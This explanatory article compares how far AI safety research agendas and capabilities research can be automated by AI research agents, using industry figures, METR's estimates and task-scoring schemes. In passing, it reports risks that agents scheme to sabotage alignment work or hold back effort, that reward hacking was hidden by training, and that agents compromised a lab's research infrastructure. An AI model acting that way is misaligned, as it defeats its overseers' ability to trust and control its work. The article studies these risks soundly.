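# Which AI safety research can be automated, compared with capabilities research

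## What it means to automate a research agenda

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Its largest technical part is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably act as their developers intend. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with less computing power. Until recently, people did nearly all of both safety and capabilities research. As of late 2026, AI research agents do a growing share of the work at the largest AI companies. These agents are AI models that propose ideas, write code, run experiments and read the results with little human help.

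A laboratory or public institute that can buy several thousand hours of agent labor has to decide which safety work to give to the agents. Research agendas, meaning lines of research with a shared goal and methods, differ greatly in how well they can use this labor. Agents can start immediately on an agenda that needs ten thousand variations of a known experiment, but if researchers haven't yet worked out what question an agenda should answer, agents may contribute little except plausible documents.

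### One project, link by link

Suppose a safety team suspects that its model behaves well only when it seems to be under test. Somebody first has to choose this question over the team's other possible projects. Then the team has to make the question precise, which is called formalization. It might measure the difference between how often the model breaks a written rule in prompts that look like an exam and how often it does so in prompts that look like ordinary office work.

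Next the team designs the experiment, choosing the models, the number of prompts, and a comparison that would rule out mundane explanations. Running it means writing code, launching jobs and fixing whatever crashes. Suppose the model breaks the rule in 2% of the exam-like prompts and 7% of the office-like ones. The team then has to interpret the result by finding out why. Perhaps the model does recognize tests, or perhaps the office prompts were longer and the rule appeared too far back in the text. Finally, someone has to judge what the result shows about the original worry, and whether a gap of five percentage points is a reason to delay a release.

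Agents handle the middle of this chain more easily than its ends. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes in *When AI builds itself* (2026) how its employees' work changes with experience. Newcomers do tasks such as fixing an export button that someone else has reported broken. Later they get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows under heavy load, and devise the approach themselves. The most senior people decide which problems to work on. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people there still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Agents at OpenAI are weakest at deciding what to do, and people often have to step in once a task runs past four hours, according to 吕 (2026) in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

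When agents speed up only the middle of a project, the work people still do limits the overall gain. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the size of that gain. If agents take over a fraction *p* of the working time and do that part *s* times faster, the whole project runs 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If design and running make up 80% of the example project and agents do both ten times faster, the project runs about 3.6 times faster. Even with infinitely fast agents, it would run only five times faster, because the people's 20% would take as long as before. Anthropic met the same effect in its own software work, where human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

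The formula also covers only time. A team that misreads its five-point gap just arrives at the wrong decision sooner.

### Assistance, partial automation and full automation

"Automated" can mean anything from a tool that finishes a line of code to a system that nobody supervises. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the nonprofit Epoch AI, breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI does. Anthropic adopted this scale in September 2026 for an index of Claude's part in the company's research and development, labeling the levels AL0 to AL5. The right-hand column below applies each level to writing and running the test, one step of the example project.

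| Level | Who does the work | In the example project |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | People; AI adds nothing | The researcher writes and runs the test alone |
| AL1, marginal | People, with an occasional lookup or some polishing by AI | The researcher asks a chatbot which statistical test fits |
| AL2, assists | People drive and review everything; AI speeds up parts | A coding tool drafts functions and the researcher checks each one |
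| AL3, collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; people make the decisions and join the pieces | An agent writes the test; the researcher picks the prompts and connects it to the lab's systems |
| AL4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a general request; people supervise, correct and approve | The researcher asks for the comparison, sends back one fault and approves the results |
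| AL5, autonomous | AI works from end to end with little or no human involvement | The agent delivers results that the team uses without checking them |

Levels 1 and 2 are assistance, levels 3 and 4 are partial automation, and only level 5 is full automation. Reuters reported that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development but did none of the measured work autonomously (*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, 2026).

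Under Epoch AI's wording, an agent "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a general request, even if a person has already settled the direction. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reads much more into the term, explaining it as AI making the more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. In Anthropic's own example, related by 吕, a data pipeline fails overnight, and an engineer hands Claude the failure report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the pipeline, compares the results and writes up what it did. This work is useful, but it doesn't involve setting a research agenda.

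The ratings are also uncertain. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), reports that Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 model-development tasks sampled from its internal records. Claude examined how staff carry out the tasks and how much AI takes part, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. Anthropic concedes that the line between collaborating and leading is subjective, and that comparing companies would require a common method and outside checks.

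Levels of automation apply to individual tasks, and an agenda contains many. Agents could lead every experiment in a field while people choose all the questions and draw all the conclusions. A claim that a field of safety research is now automated is therefore of little use without details of which tasks agents perform, what level they reach on each, and who decides whether the output is good.

### The main safety agendas

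Safety training changes a model's behavior through further training on examples, rewards or written principles. Developers use it, for example, to make a model refuse dangerous requests or stop flattering users. They usually track progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored test questions or situations.

Scalable oversight research looks for ways to supervise AI work that people could not judge unaided, usually with help from other AI systems. One method splits a hard judgment into smaller ones. Another has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Researchers also run weak-to-strong experiments, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than they are.

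Safety researchers use the term "model organism" for an AI model that they have deliberately given a flaw, such as a hidden goal. They borrowed the term from biologists, who study disease in mice. Because the safety researchers know which flaw they planted, they can study how it develops and whether their detection tools find it.

Evaluations measure what a model can do and how it tends to act. Red teaming is a form of evaluation in which testers attack the model, looking for inputs or situations that make it misbehave. Companies use both in an overall safety assessment, where they weigh all the evidence to judge how likely a new model is to be safe.

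Interpretability researchers study what a model's internal numbers represent and how the model gets from an input to an answer. With good enough tools, they could identify a model's goals, which would give them evidence about its work even when nobody can check the quality of that work directly.

Theory covers mathematical and conceptual questions, such as what it would mean for a system's goals to match its developers' intentions, under what assumptions a given training method would produce that match, and which failures people should expect from systems that nobody has built yet. Some of this work produces proofs, but much of it produces arguments that other people can only assess by thinking them through.

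### The plan for an automated alignment researcher

Researchers planned to hand alignment research to AI before any agent could do it. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, argued in 2022 for a "minimum viable product" for alignment, an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to help people align its successors. In July 2023 OpenAI founded a Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

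The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the fullest argument for the plan in 2025. His *Can we safely automate alignment research?* defines an "alignment MVP" as AI labor that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. This covers every link in the chain above, including the choice of question and the final judgment.

Carlsmith's case rests on comparing two routes to a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person at almost all intellectual work. People could try to build one with their own labor alone, or they could first build an alignment MVP and continue with its help. The MVP is no harder to build than the superintelligence, so anyone able to take the first route could also take the second. The reverse may not hold, since people might manage to build the MVP but not a safe superintelligence without its help. Carlsmith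 also expects the second route to be faster, while granting that one can dispute how much easier the MVP is to build. Developers already take a similar route for granted in capabilities research, where hardly anyone imagines people building superintelligence without AI help.

People can stay involved in research that uses an alignment MVP. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" only for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. Before that point, agents could work without waiting for approval while people evaluate the work as it appears and step in when they see a problem.

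Carlsmith expects that AI systems dangerous enough to escape human control would also be capable of expert alignment research, so the ability will probably exist at some point. Getting AI systems to use it safely is harder. The agents might be scheming, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden objective, and so sabotage the research or hold back their best work. Even honest agents might produce flawed work that people cannot tell from good research. Alignment is also a young field with few examples to learn from and few experts to give feedback, and a company may not put in the dull, task-specific effort that automation takes. If it does get its alignment MVP, it may fail to give it enough time or computing power. Carlsmith allows that even unlimited expert-level research might not be enough, but replies that automated research would still be worth having because it could produce evidence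 of how bad the situation is.

As of late 2026, AI can carry out some well-defined research tasks, but none of the systems discussed here is an alignment MVP. AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering was easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and so far they seem to be right. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company now improves its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) cautions that it is unclear how far this carries over to more complex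 work.

OpenAI says that an automated AI researcher could also serve as an automated alignment researcher. That seems right for writing and running code, which takes the same skill in both fields. It is much less certain for choosing questions and judging what results show, which people still do in both fields.

### Why relative speed matters

A safety method is useful only if it is ready before the model that needs it. Suppose the method will take two years to develop and the model three, so the method will be ready a year early. If automation doubles the speed of safety research and quadruples that of capabilities research, the method will take one year and the model nine months, so the method will be three months late. In Carlsmith's worst scenarios, AI labor massively accelerates capabilities work while safety work is still held up by slow, scarce human labor. Nobody has good measurements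 of the gap between the two speedups. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a proposal for tracking these trends, notes that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities research more than safety research. The speed of safety research would also affect how long companies pause under a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which Kaplan (2026) discusses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Each company would stop at an agreed capability limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a set milestone.

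## Why capabilities research is easy to automate, and where it is not

Most of the evidence on automated AI research comes from capabilities work, so that work is the natural baseline for judging how well a safety agenda can be automated. Agents do well at capabilities research because progress is easy to measure and mistakes usually do little harm. The main limit is the computing power (compute) needed for experiments, and much of safety research needs less of it.

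### What suits the work to agents

A capabilities researcher usually has a number to improve. During training it is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Afterwards it may be a benchmark score or the cost per token (a short chunk of text that the model reads or writes). If an agent changes the order of the training data and the loss falls from 2.35 to 2.31 on the same compute, the change clearly helped. Benchmark scores are less trustworthy, because a model may have seen the questions in training.

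Capabilities research is easier to automate when its results can be measured quickly, as they often can. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent has to make a piece of code run faster. It can edit the program, time it, undo the edit if it didn't help and try again, without waiting for a person to judge the result. Claude achieved a 52-fold speedup, compared with a fourfold speedup by skilled people, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*.

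Most of the labor in capabilities research is engineering. OpenAI says that to get an improvement into one of its main models, researchers have to design it, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs during training and fit the successful ideas into the main run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up all the others. Agents are especially good at fixing broken experiments. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues who needed this kind of help, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor, but very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

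Agents also have plenty of material to learn from, since AI researchers have been publishing papers and code for years. On the benchmark CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to rerun the analysis and confirm the results. Anthropic reports that success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper's results is much easier than coming up with the idea for the paper.

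Companies have a strong commercial reason to automate this work. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year when Benjamin Todd added it up in 2026. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that more revenue also means more money for compute. A cheaper or more capable model brings in money to cover the dull work of building tools for agents, in a way that a better theory of alignment doesn't.

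Finally, bad ideas in capabilities research do little harm. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes an Anthropic researcher who talks of being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work. If nine fail, the company has lost some compute. But a safety researcher who wrongly concludes that a model is harmless may discover the mistake only after the model is released. Agents doing capabilities research can still cause serious damage while they work, though. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a training service and paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release.

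### Where compute sets the pace

An agent that writes an experiment in ten minutes is little help to a team that has to wait a week for chips. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as agents remove other limits. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown a lot since 2025, so agents may account for only part of the rise. The limit is most severe for companies with little compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), such a gap makes it harder to run experiments, among other things.

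Researchers save compute by trying ideas on small models first, but a small experiment can make a change look worthless even if it would help a large model. This matters because, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain in training efficiency might come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scale. The sure way to test such a change is a large training run, which takes weeks no matter how many agents are available.

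Slower growth in compute would probably slow capabilities progress substantially. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In that model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. This is a theoretical result, although the paper finds the expected relation between training compute and time horizon within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

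Better models also take longer to test. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, close to the most that METR could measure without new tasks. Once a model can do most jobs that take a week, the obvious way to test an improved version is to give it harder jobs of that length, and researchers may wait days to learn whether a change helped. They can put a lot of effort into making the test faster, or look for a proxy that is easier to measure than the ability they care about.

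Some capabilities work avoids this problem. In pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, loss is still a quick and fairly good proxy for capability. Engineers who make an existing model cheaper to run don't need to measure its capability, because they aren't trying to change it. Safety researchers may avoid the problem more often, because they have always relied on proxies, many of which take minutes or hours to measure. They can't directly test whether a model behaves well only because it lacks power, since that would mean giving it enough power to take over.

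### What ten times the labor is worth

A simple formula shows how much the need for compute holds back the gains from agents. Ryan Greenblatt proposes it in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

"Progress" here is the speed of AI research and development, and each input is measured as a multiple of its earlier level. The exponents add up to one, so ten times the labor and ten times the compute give ten times the progress. Ten times the labor with the same compute gives 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times the progress.

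| Labor exponent | Where it comes from | Progress with ten times the labor, same compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Greenblatt's low alternative | 2.0 times |
| 0.55 | Greenblatt's best guess | 3.5 times |
| 0.7 | Greenblatt's high alternative | 5.0 times |
| 0.8 | An illustration, for work that needs little compute | 6.3 times |

The last exponent represents work such as writing proofs or reading transcripts of a model's behavior, which is rarely delayed by a lack of chips. It is not estimated from data. According to IT之家, Anthropic says that safety research usually needs much less compute than training leading models.

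If 0.8 is about right for some safety agenda, that agenda could keep up with capabilities research even if agents were only half as useful to it. Multiplying its labor by 4.9 would give the same 3.5-fold gain that capabilities research gets from multiplying labor by ten. But if people still have to choose every question and check every result, agents might only double the effective labor, for a 1.7-fold gain.

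Compute doesn't stay fixed either. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Total compute spending isn't the same as research compute, but if capabilities researchers got four times the compute along with ten times the labor, they would go 6.6 times faster, slightly ahead of a safety team that got only the tenfold labor.

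In the formula, ten times the labor means that everyone does everything ten times faster, including thinking and sitting in meetings. Redwood Research notes that having ten times as many workers of the same quality helps much less, so a company can't use its number of agents as the labor figure. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold. He also assumes that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from research and the rest from larger training runs, so a 3.5-fold speedup of research would make AI as a whole improve about 2.7 times faster.

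### How much of the work Claude leads

Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to the company's automation index, IT之家 reports. By August, over 90% of the work had reached at least the "collaborates" level. Anthropic sampled tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 at the finest level of detail. Claude also did the rating, so it may have overrated its own part, but that alone would hardly explain such a large rise.

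The 26% figure covers all the measured work, so it can't show whether Claude leads a larger share of capabilities tasks than of safety tasks, and it isn't evidence that Claude leads a quarter of safety research. Anthropic lists safety separately when it reports its compute use, but warns that safety's share of compute is a poor guide to the effort it puts in. It plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations enough access to monitor these figures, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

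Todd extrapolates the trend in Anthropic's data and forecasts that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. The forecast could easily be too fast, because it assumes that agents will take over the remaining tasks as readily as they took over the first quarter of tasks. OpenAI, by contrast, expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to fill a growing share of its researchers' time.

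### How much faster capabilities have improved

Agents could lead a quarter of the tasks without making the models improve any faster. The best evidence on actual speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study took 11 weeks and the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access and free use of their models, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

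METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

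Some acceleration therefore looks likely, at least on tasks with clear answers. Its cause is harder to establish, partly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, though other factors probably contributed to the faster pace in late 2025. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates that, if so, agents must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Research is only one source of AI progress, so it has to go perhaps two to three times faster for AI to improve twice as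 fast. Research in turn depends on both labor and compute. If the two matter about equally, and research compute grows no faster than before, labor has to speed up by the square of that number, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Other estimates are much lower. Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic in spring 2026 was about 1.55. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He based this on an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merge each day, and it holds only if the new code is as good as the old. Some of the difference must come from the dates, since the models improved between spring and autumn. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve, which Cotra takes as support, but this support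 is weak. METR (2026) criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and warned that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

Tadepalli thinks METR credits AI with too much. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but companies also use compute to run experiments. Suppose agents make researchers *K* times more productive. Each chip can now test better ideas, so a sensible company buys *K* times as much research compute too. By Greenblatt's formula, progress then rises by a factor of *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45, which equals *K*, with labor accounting for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to compute, with the last 20% unexplained as before. The speedup that Cotra infers would also shrink, since labor would need to go only two to three times faster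 if research compute rose with it.

The argument assumes that extra compute costs no more per unit than the compute a company already has, which Tadepalli admits is probably false. If the price climbs steeply, Anthropic would have bought less, and AI would deserve more of the credit. But to restore METR's 80%, the cost of an additional unit would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling. The argument also assumes that companies can move compute between projects quickly, and OpenAI's experience suggests that they can. When it restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute within a week.

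There is no public figure for the growth of Anthropic's research compute. Without one, Tadepalli has shown only that compute could explain much of the acceleration, and METR's 80% remains a guess based partly on evidence that outsiders can't see. METR reported that it expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the next twelve months. Tadepalli takes this as a sign that Anthropic can buy what it needs. If so, the richest companies could overcome the compute limit by spending more. A safety team that receives agents but no such budget shouldn't expect Anthropic's rate of acceleration, unless its work needs little compute.

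## Splitting an agenda into tasks and scoring it

How much a safety agenda gains from agents depends on the tasks it contains. To estimate the gain, one can list the agenda's tasks, work out how people would check each result, see how many tasks agents could do at once, and decide whether the agenda is short of labor or short of ideas. A January 2026 forecast uses judgments of this kind to score ten areas of safety and capabilities research.

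### Listing the tasks

"Evaluations" and "find out whether the model cheats" are both too broad to hand to an agent. A useful task list divides the work until dividing it further would gain nothing. The best people to ask about how to divide it are those who do the work. The January forecast, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, describes a trial interview for this purpose. It helped to ask about a specific period, such as the past month or the latest project, and to ask for concrete comparisons, such as how much faster the work would go with a certain tool. The interviewer also learned not to ask for ratings from 1 to 10.

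The list should include the share of time each task takes, because Amdahl's law uses those shares to calculate the overall speedup. Where a team has the resources for them, timed comparisons are better evidence than researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up a task.

### How people would check each result

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a metric improved. Capabilities research has a lot of this, but alignment researchers can also try to lower the rate at which a model flatters its users or reward hacks, which means scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats the measure's purpose. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) shows agents doing this kind of work on ten known failures. The results cover only failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and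 these measures are proxies for how a model misbehaves in real use.

In what Carlsmith calls normal science, researchers run experiments and interpret the data. One of his examples is a finding that training a model not to show bad intentions in its written reasoning hid its reward hacking without removing it. No single number measures how good such an experiment was, but researchers can test their interpretation by predicting what the next experiment will find. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating this work because people have a good record of evaluating science, and because alignment researchers, unlike biologists, can examine both the behavior and the internals of their subjects at computer speed.

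Conceptual research is harder to check because people can only judge it by thinking and arguing about it, as they can't test it against data or verify it formally at the time. Philosophy and forecasts of the distant future are typical examples. Carlsmith also counts much of the alignment work on overall strategy, threat models (accounts of how an AI could cause harm) and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) as conceptual.

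Whether research counts as conceptual in Carlsmith's sense depends on how it can be checked. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Answers to a question can also become easier to check over time. Researchers first discussed deceptive AI mostly in theory, and now they can run experiments on it.

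*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success. A fuzzy task lacks them, and competent experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, since almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus. The dangerous ones are hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgment is also systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model's alignment.

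Many tasks are less well defined than they look. A red-teaming agent has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret the model's actions and how to present the results. Bowkis and colleagues point out that these small decisions affect the larger judgment of whether the experiment was valid. If an agent reports that a model broke a rule in 7% of office-like prompts, the count may be correct, but it depends on someone's decision about what breaks the rule. A task list should show such decisions separately and name who makes each one.

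Even when an outcome would clearly show whether a piece of research worked, it may be unsafe to observe. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares this to testing drugs. Giving a patient the drug is very informative, but the patient may die if it fails, while a test in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what happens in the body. Capabilities researchers can usually get direct feedback safely, but nobody can safely check a method for aligning superintelligence by building a superintelligence. For each task, one should therefore ask whether a clear answer exists and whether anyone can safely find it.

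### Parallel and serial work

Work is parallelizable if many workers can do parts of it at once without waiting for one another. Running the same test on 200 models is parallelizable. Serial work has to happen in order. If each attempt to define deception starts from what was wrong with the last one, 200 researchers may not reach a good definition much sooner than five would.

The essay *a note about differential technological development* uses invented numbers to illustrate the difference between parallelizable and serial work. Suppose that aligning a very advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. 900 of these are separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 are four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people help. If advanced AI is 26 years away, then a development that brings it two years closer makes alignment come too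 late, even if that development also completes all 900 person-years of parallelizable work.

Agents would shorten the serial part of this example only if they thought faster than people. A million agents thinking at human speed would still need 25 years for it. At five times human speed, they could finish in five years, provided the work didn't involve waiting for long experiments. The example also assumes that alignment needs a lot of serial theory. In the discussion of the essay, one reader objects that a less rigorous craft of alignment may be good enough for AI of about human ability, and that this AI could then help with the rest.

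Even on parallelizable work, adding more agents eventually stops helping. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that two teams doing the same research achieve little more than one. Someone has to divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. This is easier for agents than for people in some ways, since new copies of a model can start with the same context and share code and experiment logs without years of training. But copies of one model also share its biases, so a hundred of them may all try the same idea. Hardly anyone has studied when adding agents stops helping. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents one well-defined problem and seeing when additional agents mostly duplicate work.

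Parallelizable tasks can also be too long for agents. For example, a team may need 100 simulated offices to test a model in, and 100 agents could build one each. But if one office takes a skilled person two weeks, agents that are reliable only for a day's work won't finish any unless someone first splits the job into smaller parts. An agenda made up of one-hour tasks will therefore benefit from agents earlier than one whose smallest tasks take weeks.

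### Labor-limited and insight-limited agendas

A labor-limited agenda would move faster with more workers doing known kinds of work. An insight-limited agenda needs a new idea or a better statement of the problem, which more workers may not supply. One way to tell them apart is to ask the team what it would do with ten more good engineers tomorrow. A labor-limited team has a list of experiments ready for them, and an insight-limited team probably doesn't.

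Examining the tasks that hold up an agenda gives a more detailed answer. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Demitri Africa (2026) looks at five properties of a task: how easily people can verify the output, how well they can specify the task, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many fields of knowledge the task combines. These properties tend to go together, so tasks can be grouped into four categories. The examples below come from the team in the first section, which suspects that its model behaves well only when it seems to be being tested.

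| Category | Example | Africa's forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Specified technical execution | Run the rule-breaking test on 20 more models | Nearly full automation of most such alignment tasks within 6 to 12 months |
| B. Open-ended technical work within a domain | Find out why the model breaks the rule more often in office-like prompts | On recent trends, agents can do open-ended experimental work by mid-2027, but not a full research cycle |
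| C. Formalization | Define "behaves well only under test" precisely enough to measure it | Perhaps a twofold gain from AI as a sparring partner; no big change within 18 months |
| D. Conceptual and strategic judgment | Decide whether this problem deserves more people than another one | Probably the last to be automated |

An agenda is labor-limited if its next obstacle is a category A task, and insight-limited if that obstacle is in C or D. Category B can go either way, because agents can sometimes make up for a lack of insight by trying many things. That doesn't always work. Africa cites Google DeepMind's research on debate between AI systems, which went slowly despite very strong teams and access to automation, partly because of problems that were hard to foresee.

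Some of Africa's forecasts for the four categories have better support than others. For category A, there were coding benchmarks on which models had almost reached the maximum score. The forecasts for C and D are mostly informed guesses, because there was hardly any quantitative evidence on formalization (category C), which Africa considers the main bottleneck in alignment research, and the forecast for D rests largely on what AI companies had not claimed to automate.

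An agenda can change from one type to the other. In the discussion of the essay on serial work, one reader contrasts theory, which is unusually serial, with engineering, which speeds up a great deal in wartime. The reply is that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, but that once somebody has worked out how to do it, a huge number of engineers could help with the rest. The reverse can happen when a team with thousands of agents runs out of experiments worth doing. The assessment is therefore worth repeating every few months.

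The type of agenda also affects how researchers should spend their own time. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* compares two simple models. In the additive one, people and AI each do part of the research, and the total is the sum of their work. In the multiplicative one, the value of AI's work scales with how well people direct and judge it. Suppose that people contribute 5 units of work and agents 45, and that the people become 20% better at their part. Under the additive model, the total rises from 50 to 51, a gain of 2%. Under the multiplicative model, the total rises by 20%. A labor-limited agenda is closer to the additive model, so its researchers lose little if they stop running experiments themselves. On an insight-limited agenda, researchers may contribute most by improving their understanding of the problem.

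### Scores for ten research areas

The January forecast asks in what order different areas will become ten times faster than they are today thanks to AI, so that ten years of progress take one. An area can reach this point without full automation. The forecaster scores five safety areas and five capabilities areas on seven factors, from 1 to 10, with higher numbers always favoring automation. The total is a weighted average:

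score = (sum of weight × factor score) / (sum of weights)

The weights add up to 8.6. Feedback quality and compute have the largest weights, at 2.5 each, and together make up 58% of the total. The right-hand column below shows how much each factor adds to or subtracts from the lead of capabilities research.

| Factor | Weight | A high score means | Safety average | Capabilities average | Effect on capabilities' lead |
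|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | 1.0 | Tasks are short | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.01 |
| Insight or engineering | 1.5 | Mostly engineering and routine | 4.94 | 7.09 | +0.38 |
| Data availability | 0.2 | Many papers and much open code | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.08 |
| Feedback quality | 2.5 | Clear criteria of success | 3.43 | 7.50 | +1.18 |
| Compute or labor | 2.5 | Little need for compute | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |
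| Scheming | 0.4 | Little risk of sabotage by the AI | 1.20 | 8.60 | +0.34 |
| Economic incentive | 0.5 | Companies want to automate it | 3.95 | 9.13 | +0.30 |
| Total | 8.6 | | 5.21 | 6.45 | +1.24 |

The forecaster skimmed a sample of papers from each area and read AI-written reports about the daily work there. The forecaster also used the number of papers on Google Scholar to help rate data availability, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated ten papers per area for how much insight they needed. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT then gave their own ratings for every area and factor. Apart from Haiku's contribution, the forecaster's judgments make up 62.5% of the final scores and the three models' ratings make up 37.5%.

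AI control is the study of safeguards meant to prevent serious harm even if a model is scheming. Agent scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work through long tasks. The last two columns of the next table show the totals recalculated with one factor removed and the other weights unchanged.

| Area | Feedback | Compute | Total | Without feedback | Without compute |
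|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding | 7.50 | 6.62 | 7.35 | 7.29 | 7.65 |
| Training and inference efficiency | 9.12 | 5.25 | 7.09 | 6.25 | 7.84 |
| Data generation | 6.00 | 3.88 | 6.22 | 6.31 | 7.18 |
| Post-training | 7.38 | 4.38 | 6.21 | 5.73 | 6.96 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations (safety) | 3.62 | 7.62 | 5.93 | 6.87 | 5.23 |
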